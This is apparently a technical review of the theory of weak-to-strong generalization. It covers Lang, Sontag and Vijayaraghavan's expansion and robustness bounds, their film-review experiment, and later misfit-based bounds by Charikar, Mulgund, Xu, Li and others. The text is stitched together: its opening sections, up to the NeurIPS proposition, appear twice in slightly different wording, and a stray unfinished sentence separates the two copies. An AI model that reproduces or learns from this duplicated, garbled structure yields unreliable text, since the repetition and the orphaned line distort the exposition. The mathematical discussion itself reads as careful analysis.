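# Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan's theory of weak-to-strong generalization: how it was received, extended and tested

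## What did Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan prove, and how did they test it?

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs in machine learning when a model (the student) learns only from the labels of a weaker model (the teacher) and ends up more accurate than the teacher. The teacher's labels are called pseudolabels because they stand in for the true labels and may be wrong or missing. Researchers have known since at least 2006 that a student can beat its teacher, but the current name and much of the current interest come from an experiment that OpenAI published in December 2023.

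Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, using a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned this teacher, which was roughly as capable as GPT-2, on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a far larger student, GPT-4, on those labels alone. They also fine-tuned GPT-4 on correct labels to set a ceiling. On language tasks, the student typically closed about half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. With an extra training term that favours confident answers, it closed nearly 80%, and OpenAI placed its performance between that of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The gains were much smaller in reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

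Weak-to-strong generalization is surprising because training pushes the student to reproduce the teacher's labels, mistakes included. As the research group EleutherAI points out, a student that did so perfectly would recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues suggested that the strong model already has good internal representations of the task from pretraining, so the teacher only needs to elicit them. That is plausible, but it gives no condition under which the effect should appear and no estimate of its size. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) set out to supply both in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They split the effect into pseudolabel correction, where the student makes fewer errors than the teacher on examples the teacher labelled, and coverage expansion, where the student does well on examples the teacher left unlabelled.

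### A teacher that knows two words

Their running example is a classifier for film reviews. The teacher is a rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. The student could be a bag-of-words classifier, which gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. Such a student can reach zero training error without learning anything beyond the rule, by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on every other word.

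When Lang and colleagues ran the experiment, the bag-of-words student had exactly the teacher's accuracy on labelled reviews, 89.5% on the negative ones and 67.1% on the positive ones. It called every unlabelled review negative, for an overall accuracy of 50.1%. A second student, a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT (a pretrained network that turns a text into a vector), learned from the same pseudolabels and reached 81.8%. The bag-of-words model is capable of the task, since it scores 84.9% when it trains on true labels, but it does badly with the pseudolabels because it can express the teacher's rule so easily.

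Earlier theory of weak supervision, the practice of training on cheap and unreliable labels, could not distinguish between these two students. Lang and colleagues apply a 2020 bound by Fu and colleagues to the film-review case. If the teacher errs at rate α on the reviews it labels, the bound allows the student an error of 4α(1 − α) on those reviews, which exceeds α whenever α is below 3/4. For a teacher error of 0.11, the bound on the student's error is 0.39. On unlabelled reviews, the bound allows the student to be wrong on every example, which is worse than guessing. The bound does not depend on the kind of student or how it trains, so it must also hold for the copying student and can never guarantee an improvement.

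Other work treats pseudolabels as true labels with random noise. That assumption does not fit either, because a rule or a weaker model makes the same mistake on the same input every time.

### Neighbourhoods, robustness and expansion

The theory needs three definitions. The first is the neighbourhood of an input, the set of inputs that count as similar to it. For text, this could be its fluent paraphrases. The theorems hold for any choice of neighbourhood, as long as the relation is symmetric.

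The student is η-robust at an input if the probability that it labels a randomly drawn neighbour differently from the input is at most η. When η = 0, it gives every neighbour the same label as the input, so it is adversarially robust there.

A pair of example groups, A and B, has (c, q)-expansion if, for every relevant subset U of B whose share of B exceeds q, the neighbours of U make up a share of A more than c times as large as U's share of B. In symbols, P(N(U) | A) > c · P(U | B) whenever P(U | B) > q, where N(U) is the set of all neighbours of U. With c = 0.85, for instance, a relevant subset that fills 90% of B must have neighbours filling more than 76.5% of A. The relevant subsets are those that some possible student would produce, such as the examples it robustly gets right, so expansion depends on the choice of student as well as the data.

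### Why copying a mistake is costly

In one of the paper's examples of the mechanism, the teacher labels a negative review positive because it contains the sentence "Watching it was an incredible burden". If "incredible" is replaced with "horrible", the teacher correctly labels the review negative. A student that attends to meaning will treat the two versions alike. If it copies the teacher's mistake on the first, it must also label the second positive, which contradicts a correct pseudolabel and increases its training error. When a mislabelled review has many correctly labelled neighbours, copying the one mistake forces the student to make many others.

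Copying the teacher's mistakes improves the student's score on the training objective if it removes more disagreements with the teacher than it creates. The argument therefore works only if expansion from badly labelled to well labelled examples exceeds α/(1 − α). Lang and colleagues measured this expansion in their film-review experiment. For negative reviews it was 0.17, above the threshold of 0.12, so each copied mistake creates at least about 1.4 new disagreements with the teacher. For positive reviews it was 0.32, below the threshold of 0.49, so the argument fails.

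The proof of the main theorem runs in the opposite direction, from well labelled examples to badly labelled ones, where the measured expansion is much larger. Among the examples of one true class that the teacher has labelled, α is the teacher's error rate and D is the rate at which the student disagrees with the teacher. A parallel line of theory calls D misfit.

1. A student that fits the pseudolabels reasonably well gets most of the well labelled examples right.
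2. By expansion, the neighbours of those examples make up a large share of the badly labelled group.
3. A robust student gives these neighbours the same label, and since they belong to the same class, that label is correct.
4. So the student has corrected at least that share of the teacher's mistakes. Call the share u.

What remains is bookkeeping. The student's true error can be no more than D + α, since it can be wrong only where it departs from the teacher or where the teacher is wrong. But this sum counts each corrected example twice, once as a disagreement and once as a teacher's mistake, although it is no error at all. Taking those out leaves at most D + α − 2αu. The theorem limits D so that the student must get at least three quarters of the well labelled examples right, which makes u at least 3c/4. Substituting that, and adding a term for the share ρ of examples at which the student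 is not robust, gives Theorem 4.1:

student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 3c/2) + ρ · 2α/(1 − 2α)

For a fully robust student the last term is zero, and the bound is below the teacher's error whenever D is less than 3cα/2. To meet this condition, the student has to agree closely with the teacher's labels overall, on data where the examples the teacher labels correctly are neighbors of many that it mislabels.

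In the version printed in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Lang and colleagues added a short proposition showing that the expansion condition of Theorem 4.1 fails if any student in the permitted class can match the teacher on every labelled example. Such a student gives different labels to a well labelled example and its badly labelled neighbour. It is therefore robust only at the examples with no badly labelled neighbours, and that set cannot expand into the badly labelled examples.

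This seems to me the main thing to keep in mind about the theorem.

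## What did Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan prove, and how did they test it?

In machine learning, weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a model (the student) learns only from the labels of a weaker model (the teacher) and becomes more accurate than the teacher. The teacher's labels are called pseudolabels because they stand in for the true labels and may be wrong or missing. Researchers have known since at least 2006 that a student can beat its teacher, but the current name comes from an experiment OpenAI published in December 2023.

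Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, using a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned this teacher, a model roughly as capable as GPT-2, on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a far larger student, GPT-4, on those labels alone. On language tasks, the student typically closed about half of the gap between the teacher's performance and that of GPT-4 fine-tuned on correct labels. With an extra training term that favours confident answers, it closed nearly 80% of the gap, and OpenAI put its performance between that of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The gains were much smaller in reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

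Weak-to-strong generalization is surprising because training pushes the student to reproduce the teacher's labels, mistakes included. A student that did so perfectly would recover none of the gap, as the research group EleutherAI points out. Burns and colleagues suggested that the strong model already has good internal representations of the task from pretraining, so the teacher only needs to elicit them. This explanation is plausible, but it gives no condition under which the effect should appear and no estimate of its size. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) set out to supply both in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They split the effect into pseudolabel correction, where the student makes fewer errors than the teacher on examples the teacher labelled, and coverage expansion, where the student does well on examples the teacher left unlabelled.

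### A teacher that knows two words

Their running example is a classifier for film reviews. The teacher labels a review positive if it contains the word "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and gives any other review no label. If the student is a bag-of-words classifier, which adds up a weight for each word, it can reach zero training error by giving "incredible" a large positive weight, "horrible" a large negative one and every other word zero. It would then have learned nothing beyond the teacher's rule.

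When Lang and colleagues ran this experiment, the bag-of-words student exactly matched the teacher's accuracy on labelled reviews, with 89.5% on the negative ones and 67.1% on the positive ones. It classified every unlabelled review as negative, for an overall accuracy of 50.1%. A linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT (a pretrained network that turns a text into a vector) learned from the same pseudolabels and reached 81.8%. The bag-of-words model is capable of the task, since it scores 84.9% when trained on true labels, but it did poorly here because it can so easily express the teacher's rule.

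Earlier theory of weak supervision, which means training on cheap and unreliable labels, could not distinguish between these two students. Lang and colleagues apply a 2020 bound by Fu and colleagues to the film-review case. If the teacher's error rate is α on the reviews it labels, the bound allows the student an error rate of up to 4α(1 − α) on those reviews, which exceeds α whenever α is below 3/4. With a teacher error of 0.11, the student's error could be as high as 0.39. On unlabelled reviews, the bound counts every example as an error, which is worse than guessing. The bound does not depend on the kind of student or how it trains, so it must also hold for the copying student and can never guarantee an improvement.

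A rule or a weaker model makes the same mistake on the same input every time, so other work that treats pseudolabels as true labels with random noise does not fit this setting either.

### Neighbourhoods, robustness and expansion

The neighbourhood of an input is the set of inputs that count as similar to it. For a text, these could be its fluent paraphrases. The theorems hold for any definition of similarity that is symmetric.

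The student is η-robust at an input if the probability that it labels a randomly drawn neighbour differently from the input is at most η. When η = 0, no neighbour gets a different label, and the student is adversarially robust at that input.

Two groups of examples, A and B, have (c, q)-expansion if every relevant subset U of B that makes up more than a share q of B has neighbours that make up more than c times as large a share of A. In symbols, P(N(U) | A) > c · P(U | B) whenever P(U | B) > q, where N(U) is the set of all neighbours of U. With c = 0.85, for instance, a relevant subset that fills 90% of B must have neighbours filling more than 76.5% of A. A subset is relevant if some possible student would produce it, for example as the set of examples it robustly gets right, so expansion depends on the student as well as the data.

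### Why a copied mistake brings others with it

The paper illustrates the mechanism with a negative review containing the sentence "Watching it was an incredible burden", which leads the teacher to label the review positive. If "incredible" is changed to "horrible", the teacher correctly labels it negative. A robust student gives both versions the same label, so if it copies the teacher's mistake on the first, it must also label the second positive. That contradicts the teacher's correct label and raises the student's training error. If mislabelled reviews have many correctly labelled neighbours, a robust student cannot copy the teacher's mistakes without also mislabelling some of those neighbours.

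Copying the teacher's mistakes still lowers the training error if it removes more disagreements with the teacher than it creates, so the argument works only if expansion from badly labelled to well labelled examples exceeds α/(1 − α). Wei and colleagues had used this condition in 2020 in their theory of self-training, where a model learns from pseudolabels that an earlier model produced. Lang and colleagues measured this expansion on film reviews. For negative reviews it was 0.17 against a threshold of 0.12, so each copied mistake brings at least about 1.4 new ones. For positive reviews it was 0.32 against a threshold of 0.49, so the argument fails.

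Their own proof goes in the opposite direction, from correctly labelled examples to incorrectly labelled ones, where the measured expansion is much larger. Among the examples of one true class that the teacher has labelled, let α be the teacher's error rate and D the rate at which the student disagrees with the teacher, known as misfit in a parallel line of theory.

1. A student that fits the pseudolabels reasonably well gets most of the well labelled examples right.
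2. By expansion, the neighbours of those examples make up a large share of the badly labelled group.
3. A robust student gives these neighbours the same label, and since they belong to the same class, that label is correct.
4. So the student has corrected at least that share of the teacher's mistakes. Call the share u.

What remains is bookkeeping. The student's true error can be no more than D + α, since it can be wrong only where it departs from the teacher or where the teacher is wrong. But this sum counts each corrected example twice, once as a disagreement and once as a teacher's mistake, although it is no error at all. Taking those out leaves at most D + α − 2αu. The theorem limits D so that the student must get at least three quarters of the well labelled examples right, which makes u at least 3c/4. Substituting that, and adding a term for the share ρ of examples at which the student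 is not robust, gives Theorem 4.1:

student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 3c/2) + ρ · 2α/(1 − 2α)

For a fully robust student the last term vanishes, and the bound falls below the teacher's error whenever D is less than 3cα/2.

In the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Lang and colleagues added a short proposition that clarifies the logic. If even one student in the permitted class can match the teacher on every labelled example, the expansion condition of Theorem 4.1 fails. That student gives different labels to a well labelled example and its badly labelled neighbour, so it is robust only at well labelled examples with no badly labelled neighbours, and the set of these examples does not expand into the badly labelled ones.

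The theorem therefore assumes that the student cannot copy its teacher, and expresses this assumption as a property one can try to measure. It does not explain why a pretrained model should have that property. A large language model with all its weights free to change can surely represent a two-word rule, so for such a student the condition is meaningful only if one restricts the class to models that training actually produces, as Lang and colleagues do in their experiment. They also note that a richer class of students may fit the pseudolabels better, which lowers D, but may also copy the teacher more easily, which lowers c.

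### Unlabelled examples and imperfect robustness

Theorem 4.2 covers examples without a pseudolabel. Suppose the student gets some unlabelled reviews wrong. If those reviews have correctly labelled neighbours, a robust student gets the neighbours wrong too, and so disagrees with the teacher. The unlabelled reviews it gets right have wrongly labelled neighbours. A robust student gets those neighbours right, so it disagrees with the teacher there as well. Both kinds of disagreement count towards D, so when D is small and both kinds of expansion hold, the student can get only a few of the unlabelled reviews wrong.

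The theorem generalizes Blum and Mitchell's 1998 analysis of co-training, in which each example has two "views", such as two descriptions of the same thing. The teacher sees one view and the student sees the other, and the views are independent once the true label is fixed. Lang and colleagues recover this case by counting two examples as neighbours when they share the student's view. The student is then perfectly robust, because it cannot tell neighbours apart, and expansion holds with c = 1 and q = 0. Their theorem gives exactly Blum and Mitchell's bound in this case, but it also applies when the views are dependent or the student is less than perfectly robust.

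Both theorems, as stated so far, count a student as robust at an input only if no neighbour gets a different label. This requirement is strict, since a single odd paraphrase can violate it, and weak-to-strong generalization occurs in models that nobody has trained to resist such cases. Theorem 4.3 relaxes it to robustness on average. If the student labels an input and a random neighbour differently with average probability γ, then the student fails to be η-robust on at most a fraction γ/η of inputs. For γ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, this fraction is 10%.

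In exchange, the data must satisfy a stricter condition called robust expansion. A set may have a large neighbourhood only because of a few improbable links, and an imperfectly robust student could fail on those same links. Robust expansion requires the neighbourhood to stay large after removing any set of links that together carry up to a fraction η of the total weight.

### The film-review experiment

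Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb, a collection of 50,000 film reviews, half of them for training. The teacher labelled about 6% of the reviews by comparing how often "incredible" and "horrible" occurred. A direct adaptation of Wei and colleagues' bound would need the teacher to label two-thirds.

The researchers used paraphrases as neighbours. To link a badly labelled review to a well labelled one, they had a paraphrase model rewrite the first without either word and then had GPT-4 insert the correct word. They used a classifier trained on true labels to discard rewrites that seemed to have changed class.

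Computing c exactly is intractable because it requires finding the worst-expanding set that any student in the class could produce. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan instead trained the student five times on random subsets of the labelled reviews, computed the expansion for each resulting classifier, and kept the smallest value. Five classifiers may well miss the worst set, which would make the estimate of c too high. But the procedure also finds only one neighbour per review, though there may be many, which pushes the estimate down. It is hard to say which error is larger. They proved that sampling error alone is unlikely to inflate the estimate by much, given enough data for the complexity of the student class.

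The table gives the results for labelled reviews. The bounds assume full robustness.

| | Negative reviews (label 0) | Positive reviews (label 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error, α | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Measured expansion, c | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Disagreement with teacher, D (worst run) | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bound from Theorem 4.1 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Bound from the tighter version | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's error, reported as worst run | 0.04 | 0.35 |
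| Student's error, average | 0.045 | 0.309 |

For negative reviews Theorem 4.1 gives 0.12 + 0.11 × (1 − 1.5 × 0.848), or about 0.09, which is below the teacher's 0.11. The paper reports 0.05 because it uses a tighter version of the theorem. Instead of assuming that the student gets three quarters of the well labelled reviews right, the tighter version works out the share from D, and here it comes to about 97%. The observed error of 0.04 is close to this bound. (The paper's accuracy figures imply an average error of 0.045, slightly above the supposed worst case, so its two sets of results do not quite match.)

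These bounds are not complete guarantees, because Lang and colleagues ignored the robustness term when computing them, in order to focus on expansion, as they state in an appendix. How much this matters depends on how often the student is inconsistent across paraphrases. If the term is put back into the tighter version, the bound for negative reviews stays below 0.11 as long as the student is non-robust on no more than about a quarter of them. For the simpler version, the limit is about 7%. Even if the student were shown to be robust on average, the guarantees would still be incomplete, because the experiment measured ordinary expansion and Theorem 4.3 requires robust expansion.

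For positive reviews the bound is 0.37, above the teacher's error of 0.33, and the worst student had an error of 0.35. Lang and colleagues conclude that the theory can distinguish cases where correction occurs from cases where it does not. That conclusion is too strong, because an upper bound above the teacher's error does not rule out a large improvement. The average student was slightly better than the teacher on positive reviews, at 69.1% accuracy against 67.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points across runs, so the finding of "no correction" rests on the worst of five runs. The results show only that the student improved clearly where expansion was high, and little or not at all where it was lower, which gives two data points in the direction the theory predicts.

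The student did well on unlabelled reviews, considering that it had seen none of them in training. Its average accuracy was 85.8% on the negative ones and 74.9% on the positive ones. In the worst runs its errors were 0.16 and 0.29, against bounds of 0.37 and 0.33. These bounds rely heavily on the assumption that unlabelled reviews also expand to badly labelled ones. Without it, the paper's weaker bound would be roughly 0.84 and 0.58, both worse than random guessing.

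The missing robustness term also matters more here than for labelled reviews. Theorem 4.2 applies only if disagreement and non-robustness together stay under a limit that shrinks as the expansion c shrinks, and c was just 0.16 from unlabelled negative reviews to well labelled ones. On the reported figures, the bound of 0.37 holds only if the student is non-robust on at most about 2% of those unlabelled reviews. For positive reviews, the limit is about 21%.

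Lang and colleagues describe their experiments as limited in scope and their search for the worst-expanding set as a heuristic. They used one dataset, a teacher that recognizes only two words, and a linear student on fixed features, a setup very different from fine-tuning GPT-4 on another language model's answers. Measuring expansion also requires the true labels, so the procedure as it stands can't be used to predict whether a student will outperform its teacher on a task where those labels are unavailable.

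The paper contains no new training method, but it suggests finding a notion of neighbourhood and a class of students that expand well, then fitting the pseudolabels while keeping the student as robust as possible. The theory covers only classification, and Lang and colleagues leave reward modelling to future work. The OpenAI experiment had found the effect to be particularly weak in reward modelling.

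## Can the student's disagreement with its teacher measure the gain?

In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) propose a simpler measure than expansion. They argue that the student improves on its teacher by at least their misfit, the disagreement between the two that remains after training. This paper and Lang and colleagues' are parallel work, both posted in May 2024. The final NeurIPS version of *Quantifying the Gain* cites the 2020 self-training paper by Wei and colleagues but not Lang and colleagues.

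### The projection argument

The theorem applies to regression, where a model predicts a number and its error is the average squared difference from the correct value. Pretraining has fixed the student's representation, and training on the teacher's labels adjusts only a simple final layer. The set of functions the student can learn must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. Linear final layers on a fixed representation meet this condition. The theorem also assumes that the set contains the correct function (realizability) and that training finds the function in the set closest to the teacher, but it places no restrictions on the teacher.

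Write f for the correct function, g for the teacher, s for the trained student and E for the average over inputs. Then

E(f − g)² = E(f − s)² + E(s − g)² + 2E[(f − s)(s − g)]

The left side is the teacher's error, and the first two terms on the right are the student's error and the misfit. The result follows if the last term cannot be negative. To see that it cannot, move a small fraction t of the way from s towards f. By convexity and realizability, the new function is still in the class. Its squared distance from the teacher is

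E(s − g)² + 2tE[(f − s)(s − g)] + t²E(f − s)²

If the middle term were negative, a small enough t would give a function closer to the teacher than s, but s is already the closest. Hence

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

Geometrically, training projects the teacher onto the student's class, and the inequality is a version of Pythagoras' theorem.

For a linear class the last term is zero, so the gain equals the misfit. Suppose the teacher's error has a part of squared size 9 that the class can represent and a perpendicular part of squared size 16 that it cannot, for a total error of 25. The student reproduces only the first part, so its error is 9, and the misfit and the gain are both 16.

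Now suppose that the correct function also has a part of squared size 20 outside the class. The student can't learn this part from any labels, so its error is 9 + 20 = 29, while the teacher's is still 25. The student is now less accurate than its teacher, but the misfit doesn't reveal this because it measures everything in the teacher's labels that lies outside the class, correct or not. If the correct part and the teacher's error outside the class are uncorrelated, the misfit is 20 + 16 = 36.

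Charikar and colleagues have a second theorem for such cases. If the best permitted student has error ε, the bound loosens by a term of order √ε, plus terms that shrink as the fourth root of the number of training examples grows. The bound is informative only when ε is small, meaning that the student would do very well with correct labels.

### Synthetic tasks and molecules

In the synthetic experiments, a random five-layer network supplied the correct representation. Charikar and colleagues pretrained a two-layer network as the teacher and an eight-layer network as the student, then trained final linear layers for 100 new tasks. Gain and misfit were almost equal across the tasks, even when the student's representation was only approximately right. The two stayed close when the researchers added a tanh, ReLU or sigmoid function after the final layer, which makes the class non-convex, so the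 theorem does not cover it.

For real data, Charikar and colleagues used MolBERT, a 12-layer language model for molecules, as the student. Its teachers were two-layer models of various widths with very little pretraining, and the tasks were to predict properties such as solubility. They also proposed choosing among students taught by different teachers by taking the one with the smallest difference between its teacher's error and the misfit. The table gives their results for Lipop, a dataset on lipophilicity, averaged over three splits.

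| Width of teacher | Teacher's error − misfit | Student's true error |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.897 | 1.071 |
| 48 | 0.973 | 1.129 |
| 24 | 1.033 | 1.120 |
| 64 | 1.062 | 1.144 |
| 32 | 1.062 | 1.130 |
| 16 | 1.146 | 1.195 |
| 12 | 1.150 | 1.187 |
| 8 | 1.196 | 1.240 |

The rule identifies the best student here. But the middle column should be an upper limit on the student's error in the last column, and the error exceeds it in all eight rows, so the gain was always smaller than the misfit. On ESOL, a solubility dataset, the rule again identified the best student, but four of the eight upper limits were negative and so can't hold, because a squared error can't be negative. Charikar and colleagues attribute this to the extra error terms in their second theorem. The limit in the worked example also becomes negative once part of the correct function lies outside the class (25 − 36 = −11).

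On the third dataset, FreeSolv, the rule selected a student with an error of 5.00, while the best student had an error of 3.84. Choosing the student of the widest teacher would have given the same result on Lipop and ESOL and a slightly lower error on FreeSolv (4.78), although the FreeSolv figures are noisy. The rule also requires the teacher's true error, and anyone with enough correct labels to measure that could measure each student's error directly.

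Charikar and colleagues then had the eight-layer network teach the two-layer one. Misfit now measured how much worse the student was than its teacher, instead of how much better. In the worked example, a perfect teacher would produce a misfit of 20 and a loss of 20. The same reversal occurred with the original roles when they cut the pretraining data from ten tasks of 2,000 examples to five tasks of 250, because the larger network then learned the worse representation. A large misfit can therefore mean a large gain or a large loss, depending on which model has the better representation.

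### Extending the result to classification

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy rather than squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the argument with Bregman divergences, a family of measures of difference. For a strictly convex function φ, the divergence from y to x is the gap at x between φ and its tangent at y:

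D(x, y) = φ(x) − φ(y) − ∇φ(y) · (x − y)

Taking φ(x) = x² gives squared distance. Taking φ(x) = Σ xᵢ log xᵢ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions, KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which differs from cross-entropy only by a term that depends on p alone. A generalized Pythagorean inequality holds for the whole family, and for classification it gives

student's cross-entropy ≤ teacher's cross-entropy − KL(student‖teacher)

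KL divergence is not symmetric, and the proof works only if training minimizes KL(student‖teacher), known as reverse KL. The standard way to train on a teacher's labels, with cross-entropy, minimizes KL(teacher‖student), so the theorem does not cover it.

Convexity is also a problem, because averaging the probabilities from two logistic classifiers generally doesn't produce another logistic classifier. Even a single linear output layer therefore gives a non-convex class. Mulgund and Pabbaraju solve this by giving the student k output layers and averaging their probabilities with learned weights. The inequality then holds up to an error of order 1/√k, or √(c/k) for c classes, though the theorem still requires realizability.

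They tested this method with k = 100, training only the output layers. The smallest GPT-2 model taught three larger ones on four language datasets. Every student had a lower test loss than the teacher, and larger students had larger misfits and larger gains. The theorem does not cover accuracy, but on three of the four datasets accuracy never fell as the student grew. In the image experiments, AlexNet taught a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the pattern was the same. On ImageNet the transformer exceeded the 64.2% accuracy that Burns and colleagues had obtained for the same teacher and student with ordinary cross-entropy.

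However, misfit was consistently larger than the gain in these experiments, as it had been on Lipop. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attributed this largely to a lack of realizability, since the students had a substantial test loss even when trained on correct labels. To check, they replaced the correct labels in the evaluation with the predictions of the best student trained on correct labels, which makes the target realizable by construction. Gain and misfit then matched much more closely.

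This supports their diagnosis, but it also changes what "gain" means. In the worked example with a misfit of 36, the squared distance from the best possible student is 45 for the teacher and 9 for the trained student. The gain by this measure is 36, equal to the misfit, even though training raised the error on the real task from 25 to 29.

### Doing without convexity and realizability

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, independently proved much the same inequality for reverse KL, also assuming convexity and realizability. Another theorem in the paper still assumes convexity but not realizability, and allows for a finite training set. These changes add error terms similar to those in Charikar and colleagues' result.

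The practical argument for reverse KL is that ordinary KL pushes the student to match the teacher's whole distribution, including its unreliable low probabilities, while reverse KL lets the student concentrate on the answers the teacher is confident about. In reward-modelling experiments with GPT-2 models, reverse KL produced a more accurate student than ordinary KL in all 12 settings. When trained on a reverse loss, the student matched or beat its teacher in 10 of the 12.

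Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, remove both convexity and realizability. They treat the teacher as random, since different training data would have produced a different teacher, and average over the possible teachers as well as the inputs. For squared error, their proof amounts to limiting the size of the last term in the expansion above instead of showing that it cannot be negative. In expectation,

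student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + 2 · √(student's error) · √E(s − ḡ)²

where ḡ is the average of all the teachers that could have led to this particular student. If the student's predictions equal this average, the extra term vanishes and the gain equals the misfit.

This generality makes the bound harder to use, because the extra term contains the student's true error and an average over teachers that nobody can compute in practice. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining a gain than for predicting one. Xu and colleagues work out one case in full, a ridge regression in which the student becomes much larger than the teacher. The extra term goes to zero and the misfit settles at a positive value, so the student must improve. But in this set-up the systematic part of the teacher's predictions becomes negligible beside the random part as the dimension grows. The student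 improves by reproducing less of the noise, which is very different from a pretrained model drawing on what it learned about a task in pretraining.

Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Qwen models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. Students that learned from the averaged predictions of several teachers had lower test loss than students of a single teacher. This result agrees with the theory, but averaging also improves the labels, so almost any theory would predict it.

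Their results appear to support reverse losses less strongly than Yao and colleagues' results do. Reverse cross-entropy beat ordinary cross-entropy for all six pairs of models on a helpfulness dataset, but for only one of six on a harmlessness dataset. Losses that combined the two directions were best, or tied for best, in all 12 comparisons.

### Identical data, opposite gains

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account of what happens without realizability, for squared error and a student that projects onto a linear class:

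gain = (teacher's error outside the class) − (correct function outside the class)

Both quantities are squared sizes, so the worked example gives 16 − 20 = −4. In terms of what one can observe, the same gain is

gain = misfit − 2E[f · (g − s)]

Unlike the misfit, the second term can't be measured without correct labels, because it depends on whether the part of the teacher's labels that the student left out agrees with the correct function. Under realizability this term is zero, so Charikar and colleagues could ignore it.

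Li and Cai construct two cases that nobody could tell apart without correct labels. In a version with a single teacher, let u, z and v be independent coin flips with values +1 and −1, and let the student represent only combinations of u and z. The teacher's label is 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z, with a misfit of 1.

| | Correct function is u/2 + v | Correct function is −u/2 − v |
|---|---|---|
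| Teacher's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Misfit | 1 | 1 |
| Gain | −1 | 3 |

The inputs, the teacher's labels and the trained student are the same in both columns. So any procedure that uses only these must get the sign of the gain wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases, no matter how much unlabelled data it has.

Li and Cai derive the range of possible gains given a limit on how much of the correct function lies outside the class. If the squared size of that part, which is also the student's lowest achievable error, is at most A, a misfit above 4A guarantees a gain. In the worked example, the misfit would have to exceed 80. Otherwise, establishing a gain requires correct labels, though perhaps not many. For a single teacher, the required number grows with the variance of the label noise, falls with the square of the gain, and does not depend on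 the dimension of the student's representation.

These results apply to learners whose predictions are a linear function of the labels, such as a linear layer on fixed features, and Li and Cai tested them only on synthetic data. The identity also changes for learners such as ridge regression, which shrink their predictions towards zero, because the teacher's errors can partly cancel the shrinkage. But one simple counterexample is enough to prove the impossibility result, which rules out misfit as a general test of whether a student has improved.

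### How this differs from expansion

Both the projection argument and the expansion argument attribute the gain to the teacher's mistakes that the student cannot fit. If the student's class contains the teacher, the misfit is zero and the projection bound does not guarantee any improvement. Lang and colleagues' expansion condition also fails in this case.

The two arguments differ in what keeps the student from copying its teacher. The projection argument relies on the student's function class, which must be convex and contain the correct function, and makes no use of similarity between inputs. The expansion argument needs neither condition on the class and relies on neighbourhoods and robustness instead.

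Greater disagreement with the teacher lowers the limit on the student's error in the projection bound but raises it in Lang and colleagues' Theorem 4.1, because a student that departs from its teacher may be correcting a mistake or making a new one. In the notation of that theorem, the gain in accuracy with two classes is exactly 2αu − D, where u is the share of the teacher's mistakes that the student corrects. The gain equals D only if every disagreement is a correction. D alone does not determine u, but expansion puts a lower limit on it.

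On Lang and colleagues' positive film reviews, for instance, the student disagreed with its teacher on up to 29% of labels, but the average gain in accuracy was only two percentage points. One therefore cannot infer the gain in accuracy from the number of changed labels. This does not contradict the projection theorems, which concern squared error and cross-entropy.

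## What did the data-centric and transfer-learning accounts add?

Several later theories of weak-to-strong generalization cite Lang and colleagues only in passing, as one explanation among others. At least one paper builds on their work directly. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, reuse the definitions of expansion and robustness and much of the proof to ask which examples let a student learn more than its teacher knows. (*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* is by a different Lang and is not a follow-up.)

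### Easy patterns, hard patterns and overlap

Shin and colleagues sort examples by the patterns they contain. The teacher can use easy patterns, but only the student can use hard ones. An example may be easy-only, hard-only or an overlap example, which contains both kinds of pattern. Overlap density is the share of examples that are overlap examples.

In film reviews, the easy pattern might be the word "horrible" and the hard one a sarcastic tone. If a review has both, the teacher labels it correctly because of the word, and the student can learn from that label that the tone indicates a negative review. It can then classify sarcastic reviews that don't contain the word. The student can't learn about tone from reviews that have only the word, and the teacher's labels are too unreliable to learn from when a review has only the tone.

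The theorem applies expansion from correctly labelled overlap examples to mislabelled hard-only ones. Among the hard-only examples of one true class, let α be the teacher's error rate and Dₕ the student's rate of disagreement with the teacher. Among the correctly labelled overlap examples, let Dₒ be the rate of disagreement and ρ the share at which the student is not robust. Then, on hard-only examples,

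student's error ≤ Dₕ + α − 2cα(1 − Dₒ − ρ)

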